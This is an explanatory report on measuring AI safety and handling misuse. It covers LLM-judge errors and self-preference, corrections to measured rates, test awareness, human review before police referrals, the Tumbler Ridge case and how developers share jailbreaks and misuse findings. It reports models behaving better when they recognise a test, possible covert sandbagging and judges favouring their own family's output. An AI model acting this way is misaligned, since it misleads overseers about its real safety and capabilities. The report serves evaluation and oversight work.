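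Three specialised safety classifiers labelled the answers as harmful or not, and agreement between pairs of them (kappa) was only 0.47 to 0.66. Overall, they flagged similar shares of the answers, between 14% and 20%. But Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the answers about fraud and scams, while the other two flagged about 15%. ShieldGemma also flagged more answers about explosives than either of the others. The overall shares alone would not show that ShieldGemma almost never flagged fraud.

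The strongest evidence against relying on judges comes from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Six models judged about 350 GPT-4o mini responses, answering six yes-or-no questions about each. One group of prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics.

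The table shows how much the judges agreed on the English responses, using raw agreement and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.

| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74%, alpha −0.04 | 92%, alpha 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8%, alpha 0.40 | 95%, alpha 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90%, alpha 0.19 | 90%, alpha 0.78 |
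| Does it give warnings? | 82%, alpha 0.13 | 81%, alpha 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77%, alpha 0.54 | 77%, alpha 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85%, alpha 0.19 | 54%, alpha 0.03 |

The six judges agreed no better than chance on whether financial and similar advice was safe. Much of the disagreement seems to be about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. A more detailed rubric could settle that question, and the lack of one may partly explain why these judges did worse than Li and colleagues' judges.

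Some of the inconsistency was within a single judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one response safe in English but marked its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings that the English version also lacked. But consistent verdicts aren't strong evidence of accuracy. GPT-4o mini, judging its own responses, gave the same safety verdict on all the advice and decisions in all six languages. The study had no human labels, so it shows that the judges disagreed but not which were right.

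A flawed judge can be good enough for ranking models, even if the rates it reports are wrong. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 26 models by how often they flattered users, posed as human or otherwise encouraged unhealthy attachment. Replacing the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation of at least 0.96). But a judge that missed half of every model's violations would also leave the ranking unchanged, and it would halve every reported rate.

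### Correcting a measured rate

The correction that Pinterest applies to its labels also works for a model judge. Written with sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), it is:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 12% of 1,000 transcripts unsafe. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.80, or 8.75%. Of the 120 transcripts it marked unsafe, about 46 were safe, and it missed about 13 unsafe ones.

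Correcting for a judge model's errors can change a measured rate substantially. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the measured rate is 30%, the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. The corrected rate is zero, because a judge with that specificity would wrongly flag 30% of cases even if none were truly positive.

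The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled transcripts. Suppose the figures of 0.85 and 0.95 come from 100 labelled transcripts, on which the judge caught 17 of 20 harmful ones and cleared 76 of 80 harmless ones. The variance formula from Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5% to 15% for the true rate. Having the judge grade a million more transcripts would narrow this only to about 3% to 14.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 harmless transcripts, because the judge's false-alarm rate is estimated from only four mistakes on them. With 1,000 labelled transcripts in the same proportions, the interval would be about 6% to 12%.

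These ranges assume that the judge is equally accurate on labelled and unlabelled transcripts. This assumption often fails when a developer compares two models. Suppose two models both misbehave in 8.75% of conversations, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 on the first model's transcripts and 0.90 on the second's. If the developer measures specificity only on the first model and uses it for both, the second model's corrected rate is 14.5%.

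In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found in real data that a judge can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's, where random guessing would score zero. Correcting both models' scores with the same human labels could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to rule out a mistake. A fair comparison therefore needs human labels for each model's answers.

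PPI++, a more recent method, combines a few human labels with many machine labels and is less fragile when the judge is poor. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and the developer adjusts their result using the judge's labels:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all transcripts − judge's rate in sample)

Suppose people find violations in 9% of a random sample of 200 transcripts, and the judge flags 13% of the same sample and 12% of all 10,000 transcripts. The judge's rate is one percentage point higher in the sample than overall, so the sample probably contains slightly too many violations. With λ, the weight on the correction, set to 1, the estimate is 9% + (12% − 13%), or 8%. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's labels are nearly worthless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human figure of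 9%.

Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can become biased if the labelled sample differs from the rest of the test. Drawing the sample at random from the transcripts being assessed avoids this, though a random sample may contain no cases of a very rare harm.

Correcting for a judge's errors can't produce a reliable defect rate if the judge flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge used on AI agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. If such a judge flagged 10% of an agent's replies, the true rate might be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. If it flagged none, the true rate could be almost anything.

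### When a judge favours its own family

Judges also make mistakes that depend on who wrote the text or how it is presented. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, a particular style and answers in a particular position. Style preferences are a problem in safety tests because models often format refusals differently from other answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the position effect in four families of open models from 2024. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again with the order swapped. The winner changed in 55% of cases. Random guessing would change the winner about half the time, so a higher figure suggests a systematic preference for one position. Grading one transcript at a time avoids this problem.

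A judge's favouritism towards its own model family is harder to measure, because a Qwen judge that often prefers Qwen's answers may be right. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Each of the four families received more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have shown a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. On the corrected measure, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

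Models can favor their own output even when the grading criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written the code as it was if an unrelated model had. Such errors were uncommon, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe something a response should not do, which are common in safety rubrics. Using a panel of judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

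Hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer doesn't help much either. It removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. That result is less reassuring because it measures the effect of the label, and most of the bias seems to come from the text itself.

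The bias doesn't appear in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that judges failed their own family's answers less often. A developer might grade a competitor's model with its own judge in an exercise like the one in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. It should still have an unrelated judge regrade a sample, because bias could make the competitor's model look worse than it is.

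### How the test changes the score

Even a perfectly accurate judge can produce a misleading assessment if the test differs from how people use the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 graded tests on six leading models, covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work on a task.

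Two of the scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, divides a question among several calls to the model and merges the results. It lowered the score by an average of 7.3 points, apparently because most of the separate calls no longer included the multiple-choice options. The effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

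In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without the options, scores were about 5 points higher on the bias test and about 20 points higher on the sycophancy test. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the open ones, so part of the gap may come from the different scoring methods. In the main study, scoring refusals by searching for keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

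Giving the model documents can change the result even more. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Qwen 2.5 7B harmful questions. It answered 16% accurately with no documents, 83% with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, and 2% with irrelevant documents. The 2% may make the model look safer than it is, because across the five models they tested, more of the refusals in that condition were for lack of information. The same model might well answer once it has the right document.

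A recipient therefore needs to know the test format, the scaffold and any documents or tools the model had. Gringras tested fairly ordinary safety traits, so these effects may differ in size in tests for catastrophic misuse, but a developer can't assume that those tests are unaffected.

### When the tested model recognises a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Correcting for the judge's errors can't fix this, because the score would be too high even if the judge graded every transcript correctly.

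Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran 55 harmful prompts 500 times each on the open model Qwen3-32B. The model refused 35% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 43% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. The overall refusal rate was 45%, ten points higher than in the runs with no mention of a test.

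Recognising a test may not have caused the whole difference, since a blatantly harmful prompt could lead the model both to refuse and to mention testing. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about a test into reasoning that hadn't mentioned one. In their main comparison, the model's refusal rate was about 22 percentage points higher after a sentence about testing its willingness to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow instructions. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but only for prompts chosen because they often made the model mention a test. Similar experiments on other open models found only small changes in behaviour.

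Researchers have also altered a model's internal activity. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn describes one such experiment from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Suppressing some internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

A developer can report how often the tested model mentioned being tested, and give the results with and without the transcripts where it did. This takes little effort, but it misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all six open models distinguished tests from ordinary use somewhere in their internal activity. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being tested, and warns that monitoring a model's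 outputs will miss any change in behaviour that the model doesn't mention.

A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Transformer reported that OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

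## Human review before a user is reported

In the running example, the classifier and the second check left about 286 flagged conversations, about 86 of them harmful. Suppose investigators read all 286, confirm 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the second check | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |
| Confirmed by investigators | about 77 | about 10 | 88% |

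The investigators can achieve this with a lower likelihood ratio than the software's second check (18 against 45) because a much higher share of the cases they start with are harmful.

They also dismiss about nine harmful conversations. Including those the software missed, 23 of the original 100 lead to no action. If the developer reported every confirmed case to the police, about ten of those cases would be harmless conversations.

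### Working through a case

Anthropic publishes the stages of its misuse investigations: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Investigators establish what a user was doing and how before they try to identify the user. After banning the accounts, the company uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies. A police report needs a more careful investigation than a ban because it requires evidence about a person and what that person may do next, in addition to evidence that the account broke the rules.

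The investigator should start with the original conversation, including the model's replies. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his queries without ChatGPT's answers. If so, the investigators couldn't tell whether he had raised the violence himself or was continuing a story the chatbot had helped develop.

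Next, the investigator should write down the most plausible innocent explanation and look for evidence against it. In the virus case, she could check whether the plan includes steps that a vaccine project wouldn't need. For threats of violence, the most telling details are usually those that connect the conversation to real life, such as a named victim, a photograph of a weapon or a map of a building.

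Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a fictional murder from someone planning a real one. He thinks a credible threat can only be identified from behaviour over several sessions (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*).

Some questions need a specialist. A virologist can judge whether an experiment makes sense for a vaccine, and OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases of possible violence. The specialist should see the evidence before hearing the investigator's conclusion, because hearing the conclusion first makes it easy to agree.

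The investigator then records what she read, which explanations she considered, which criterion she applied and what she still doesn't know. These notes are useful when the rules change. In March 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). With good notes, a company could quickly find the cases it had rejected only because an attack didn't seem imminent, instead of reading everything again.

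A decision as serious as reporting a user needs a second reviewer. Suppose a second investigator with the same error rates reads the 87 confirmed conversations, and the developer reports only those that both investigators confirm. If their mistakes were independent, fewer than one harmless conversation would remain, but the developer would also miss another eight harmful ones. But two people trained on the same policy will often make the same mistakes. If the second investigator wrongly confirmed half of the ten harmless conversations among the 87, precision would rise only to about 93%.

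Requiring two people to agree before reporting a user reduces false reports but increases missed threats. When a missed threat could lead to deaths, the developer should also get a second opinion on close cases that the first investigator wants to dismiss.

### Deference and fatigue

People who work with a computer's advice tend to follow it even when their own evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias and have observed it in pilots and doctors. Those findings don't show how large the effect would be among a developer's investigators, because reading chat logs is a different task. But the conditions are similar, since an investigator who sees a score of 0.93 before opening a conversation already has a reason to read the conversation as a threat.

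Even occasional deference greatly reduces precision when most flags are false. Suppose the investigators accept one flag in five without really checking it and judge the rest as before. They now confirm flags on about 79 harmful conversations and 48 harmless ones, and precision falls from 88% to 62%. They also miss fewer harmful conversations, so a manager who looked only at missed threats would conclude that review had improved.

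Fatigue can have the opposite effect. About 70% of the conversations in the queue are harmless, so a tired investigator may start dismissing conversations by habit. If investigators dismissed a fifth of the queue unread, they would miss another 15 harmful conversations. Precision would stay at 88%, because correct and incorrect confirmations would fall by the same proportion. A developer that checks only the cases its staff confirmed would not notice the additional missed conversations.

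Better software can reduce reviewers' workload. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a classifier for child abuse images that gives reviewers a score for each image. In early testing with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Each flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. Sorting by score can put the worst images first, but reviewers could defer to the scores if they see them before judging the image.

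### Testing the investigators

Developers can test investigators by planting cases in their queue, just as they can test a classifier by planting cases in its traffic. The planted cases should include difficult harmless ones, such as violent fiction with realistic detail, because every investigator will look accurate if the cases are obvious.

If investigators wrongly confirm two of 40 known harmless cases, the measured error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the true rate were 17%, precision in the running example would be about 69% instead of 88%.

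To measure how much investigators defer to the software's score, a developer can give the same cases to two groups and show the score to only one. If that group wrongly confirms far more of the harmless cases that scored high, the score is influencing its judgement. The developer could then hide the score until investigators have recorded a first judgement. In its public description of its process, OpenAI says that trained staff assess flags in context, but doesn't mention whether they see a score first.

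A random sample of dismissed cases also needs a second review by someone who doesn't know the first decision. This is the only one of these checks that can find real threats the investigators dismissed. Appeals can't find them, because users don't appeal when the case against them is dismissed.

### Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooter had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the flagged account, and some urged managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

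OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in 2025 without telling the police. At the time, it referred users to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return didn't catch.

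On February 10, 2026, the user killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home, then five children and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after hearing about the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and gave that to the police too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for failing to alert police, shortly before the first families sued, according to WTOP's *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

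OpenAI and the plaintiffs dispute what the reviewers concluded in June 2025. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the RCMP. The plaintiffs say company leaders vetoed the recommendation. OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the executive the plaintiffs blame took part in the decision, and rejected the claim that the people making such decisions don't prioritise safety.

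The conversations might help settle this, but they aren't public. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave them to the RCMP and has asked the US court to keep thousands of messages sealed. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

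Under OpenAI's looser criteria, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer the case. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that work on the criteria had begun several months earlier. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (2026) reported that the company didn't answer when asked exactly when the changes took effect.

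Referrals then rose sharply. OpenAI had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also draws on The Wall Street Journal. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that pace, the annual total would be over 25 times the top of the earlier range. The new criteria may not explain the whole increase, since some of it may come from better detection or more users.

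### Was it detection, review or the threshold?

A missed threat can result from a failure of detection, of review or of the threshold for reporting, and each needs a different remedy.

| | Evidence from Tumbler Ridge | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software flagged the first account, but OpenAI didn't find the second until after the attack | Better recognition of returning users |
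| Review | The plaintiffs say staff recognised a credible threat; OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning | Specialist advice, written reasons and a second opinion |
| Threshold | OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk, and says it would refer the same account today | Criteria that allow for undisclosed or distant plans |

The second account is the clearest failure of detection. It also shows a weakness of banning someone without doing anything else. The ban closed one account to the user, but it ended OpenAI's chance to watch that account for more specific plans.

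If the plaintiffs are right about the reviewers, the review worked, and either the threshold was wrong or managers misapplied it. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the same account today is further evidence that the threshold was the problem, though not conclusive. The company loosened its criteria but also brought in mental health and behavioural experts, so it may now interpret the same messages differently. Written reasons from June 2025 would show whether the reviewers doubted that the threat was real or only that it was imminent.

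### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

The requirement that a threat be imminent is the weakest part of the old rule. An attack eight months away isn't imminent, but the police have much more time to prevent it. People planning violence also have little reason to tell a chatbot the date.

A report to the police can be useful even when the developer's evidence is inconclusive, because the developer sees only part of a person's life and the police may be able to add information that the developer doesn't have. CityNews reported that the Tumbler Ridge shooter had lost a Roblox account over a game that simulated a shooting spree, and that posts attributed to her on a website about gore described watching violent content as addictive. These signs and her ChatGPT conversations would have been more worrying together, though none of them proved that she was planning an attack.

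The strongest argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack is much worse than an unnecessary police visit. If it were 1,000 times as bad, weighing the harm of the two errors, as when choosing a classifier's cut-off, would favour reporting anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of planning an attack. In the running example, the police would then receive all of the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations, since 0.9% of them are harmful.

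But the arithmetic holds only if the ten-thousandth report is as useful as the first. Police who receive a hundred false reports for every true one will investigate each less carefully, and may miss the true one. A report also prevents nothing if police can't or don't act on it. If police prevented only one in four of the attacks a developer reported, the benefit of reporting would be a quarter as large and the threshold should be about four times as high.

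False reports also cause harm. OpenAI defended its old threshold partly on the grounds that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Leyton-Brown told CityNews about parents who came under suspicion after automated systems flagged photos of their children in the bath, and about innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that biased training data could lead monitoring tools to flag members of minority groups more often. Investigators who defer to the tools would pass that bias on to the police.

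People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Al-Sibai described an angry reaction from users after OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threatening conversations to the police. Some of those who keep quiet would have benefited from being directed to help, and a few may be dangerous. A lower threshold could therefore leave the developer with less information about the people it is trying to find.

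In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff debated the case of a Texas teenager who had role-played shooting up his school and uploaded a map of the school, pictures of classmates he imagined killing and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI didn't report him, and employees know of no violence since. By the signs described above, this was still a strong case for a report, and the lack of known violence doesn't show that the decision was right. A developer can't set a sensible threshold for reporting by looking only at whether one person went on to attack.

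OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, it linked to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian farmer, but it didn't publish how many of its 200 or more referrals led to arrests or turned out to be unfounded. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. The number of unfounded referrals would be the most useful figure to include, though OpenAI would need the police to tell it what they found.

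On balance, OpenAI was right to stop requiring a stated target, means and timing before reporting a user. But the threat should still be credible, and a developer should have evidence that it concerns real people. In less certain cases, a developer can do more than ban the user without calling the police. OpenAI may notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact. These options won't help if the parent is in danger or the user hasn't chosen anyone.

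Companies may not be left to make this choice alone. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting, and 41 lawsuits now ask a US court to hold OpenAI responsible for not warning anyone. One plaintiff compares ChatGPT to a psychotherapist, who must protect people threatened by a patient under California law. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Sharma points out that therapists, unlike AI companies, are also trained to assess threats. If courts held developers liable only for threats their staff had read, developers would have a reason to reduce human review.

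### What changes in law when a person looks

In the United States, whether someone at the company opened the evidence can affect what the police may do with it. In Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software detected that images attached to a user's emails matched images that its employees had previously classified as child abuse material. Google reported the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), as the law required, but nobody at Google had opened his attachments. NCMEC forwarded them to the police, also without opening them, and an officer viewed them without a warrant.

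The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies. Police may repeat a company's search without a warrant as long as they go no further than the company did. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) calls this the private search exception. The prosecution relied on it, arguing in effect that the officer had only looked at what Google's software had already found.

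Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Wilson*, Berzon (2021) rejected that argument, and the court vacated the conviction. The officer was the first person to view the attachments and learned more from them than Google's report conveyed. The government also hadn't established that the attachments were exact duplicates of images Google's employees had seen. Even if they were, Berzon wrote, the employees' viewing of another person's copy didn't reduce Wilson's right to privacy in his own.

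Courts disagree on this. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that in November 2020 a California state appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same search.

The reasoning in *Wilson* probably applies more strongly to a misuse classifier, because Google's software compared images with ones people had already examined, whereas a classifier estimates whether a new conversation is harmful. If a developer sent police a conversation that none of its employees had read, a court following *Wilson* might well require a warrant before an officer opened it. If one of the developer's investigators had read it first, police could more easily argue that they were only repeating her search.

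That argument applies only to what the investigator opened. If she reads an account summary and six of the 300 conversations behind it, she has examined only those six conversations. Her notes should list them, and the report to the police should separate them from anything that only software has processed.

*Wilson* shows how easily a chain of organisations can pass on a serious accusation without anyone looking at the evidence. It doesn't require developers to review every finding before sharing it, nor does it establish that a human reviewer's judgement would be correct.

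### Matching the review to the consequence

Reviewers can't realistically investigate every finding in full. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI's referrals for possible violence averaged only two or three a day in the third quarter. Reviewers could get specialist advice and a second opinion on each referral, but doing so for every child-safety report would be very hard.

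The depth of review should depend more on the consequences of a mistake than on the classifier's confidence. The following division is a reasonable starting point.

| Finding and recipient | Likely harm if it is wrong | Review before sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack pattern without user data, sent to another developer | Wasted work and blocked legitimate requests | Automatic tests, with people checking a sample |
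| Account details, sent to another developer | An innocent user loses access to several services | One investigator reads the evidence |
| Match with a known abuse image, sent to NCMEC | A wrongful criminal investigation | A person opens the file where possible, and the report states whether anyone did |
| Possible violence by a user, sent to police | A police visit, an arrest or worse | Full investigation, specialist advice if needed, and a second decision |

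An attack pattern, such as a jailbreak template, is well suited to automatic sharing because it needn't identify anyone and the recipient can test it. Attackers may also move to another developer's model within hours, so if every pattern had to wait for an investigator, many would arrive too late. Reviewing them all would also leave the investigator less time for cases involving people.

A pattern that looks purely technical may contain a user's own words, and an internet address or payment detail can identify a person. The software should remove such details and send an investigator anything it can't clearly separate from a user. A mistake can also spread across companies. If five developers automatically block the same harmless phrase, a researcher who uses it can't simply switch to another company's model.

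Sampling can catch frequent mistakes but will often miss rare ones. If 10% of the patterns in a large batch are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 26%. To catch more mistakes, a developer could have a person check the first example of each new type of attack, and could sample more heavily from patterns that would block a lot of ordinary traffic.

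## Exchanging misuse findings between developers

A misuse finding can still be useful after a developer bans the user, because the user can go to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. A Russian operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video generators. Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware also looked into what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that they went ahead.

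Later reports contain similar cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. The biology platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 had sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Companies tend to publish their most striking cases, so these examples don't show how often banned users move elsewhere.

Developers may also see different parts of the same activity. In the malware cases from 2025, OpenAI's models refused openly malicious requests, and the users mostly asked for pieces of code or text that an ordinary programmer might also want. Two developers could each see half of an attack and find nothing wrong, but recognise the attack if they shared what they had seen.

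A tip from another developer also eases the base-rate problem. Suppose a developer shares the email addresses behind its confirmed findings, 88% of which are correct, as in the running example. If half of the people correctly identified also misuse a second developer's service, an account there with a matching address has about a 44% chance of being misused. For an account chosen at random, the chance might be one in many thousands. If the second developer's investigators are as accurate as the first's (a likelihood ratio of 18), about 93% of the cases they confirm will be actual misuse. This assumes that the two teams' mistakes are independent.

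### Copied errors, lockouts, commercial abuse and leaks

The investigators in the running example wrongly confirmed about ten harmless conversations as misuse. If each came from a different user, and five other developers automatically banned everyone on the list, ten people could lose access to six services because of one company's mistakes. The extra bans could also look like corroboration. Someone who mistook a second developer's ban for the result of an independent investigation would put the chance of real misuse above 99%, when it was still 88%.

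To prevent this, a shared finding should name the company that made it and state whether anyone else has checked it independently. The recipient should treat it as a reason to look at its own records.

An innocent person can be banned even if investigators describe the misuse correctly. Anthropic found that criminals had used a stolen API key, a credential that lets software use a paid account, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. The account details belonged to a victim, so a developer that shared them without explaining this would risk other companies banning the victim.

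When developers share account details, a user can lose access to every service. That is the intended result for a gang that builds tools to steal passwords, but it would be an excessive penalty for someone whose only offence was using a chatbot from an unsupported country. Developers also have different rules, so a user who broke one company's policy may have done nothing wrong under another's. Developers should therefore share account details only for serious harms that every participant prohibits.

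Findings can also contain commercial information. A list of accounts behind a reseller is partly a customer list, and a collection of jailbreaks shows where a rival's product is weak. A company could tell the rival's customers about those weaknesses, or send the rival exaggerated findings so that it bans some of its own customers. The usual safeguard is to restrict how recipients may use a finding, but senders can rarely check what happens inside another company's systems. They can at least remove sales figures and customer names that the recipient doesn't need.

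Sharing working jailbreaks creates a risk of leaks. If six companies hold the same collection and each has a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the chance that at least one does is about 11%. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends access tiers, enforceable handling rules and strong security for the sharing system itself. In a biological case, a developer can often describe how the user got around the safeguards and leave out the laboratory details.

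Sharing methods without identities avoids most of the harm to innocent users, but it makes leaks a greater concern. Developers should still share both methods and identities when the harm from misuse is serious.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had already helped, less formally, to notify researchers at other members when Anthropic published jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports. As of May 2026, six companies were taking part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

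The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column applies them to the invented virus case.

| Category | The Forum's examples | In the virus case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, tampering with training data | Any wording that got past the classifier |
| Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them | Threat actors, attack routes, technical indicators | The reseller and the linked accounts, if they evaded the developer's access rules |
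| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, cyberattacks, model autonomy | Test results showing that the model could give dangerous help with such work |

Some ordinary misuse doesn't clearly fit, such as a fraud gang paying for an account and using it to translate messages, because the gang is neither breaking into a model nor manipulating it. Companies evidently have other ways to share such cases. OpenAI sent indicators from several malware operations to unnamed industry partners. It also wrote that information it and Meta had each shared about scammers led to further investigations and enforcement.

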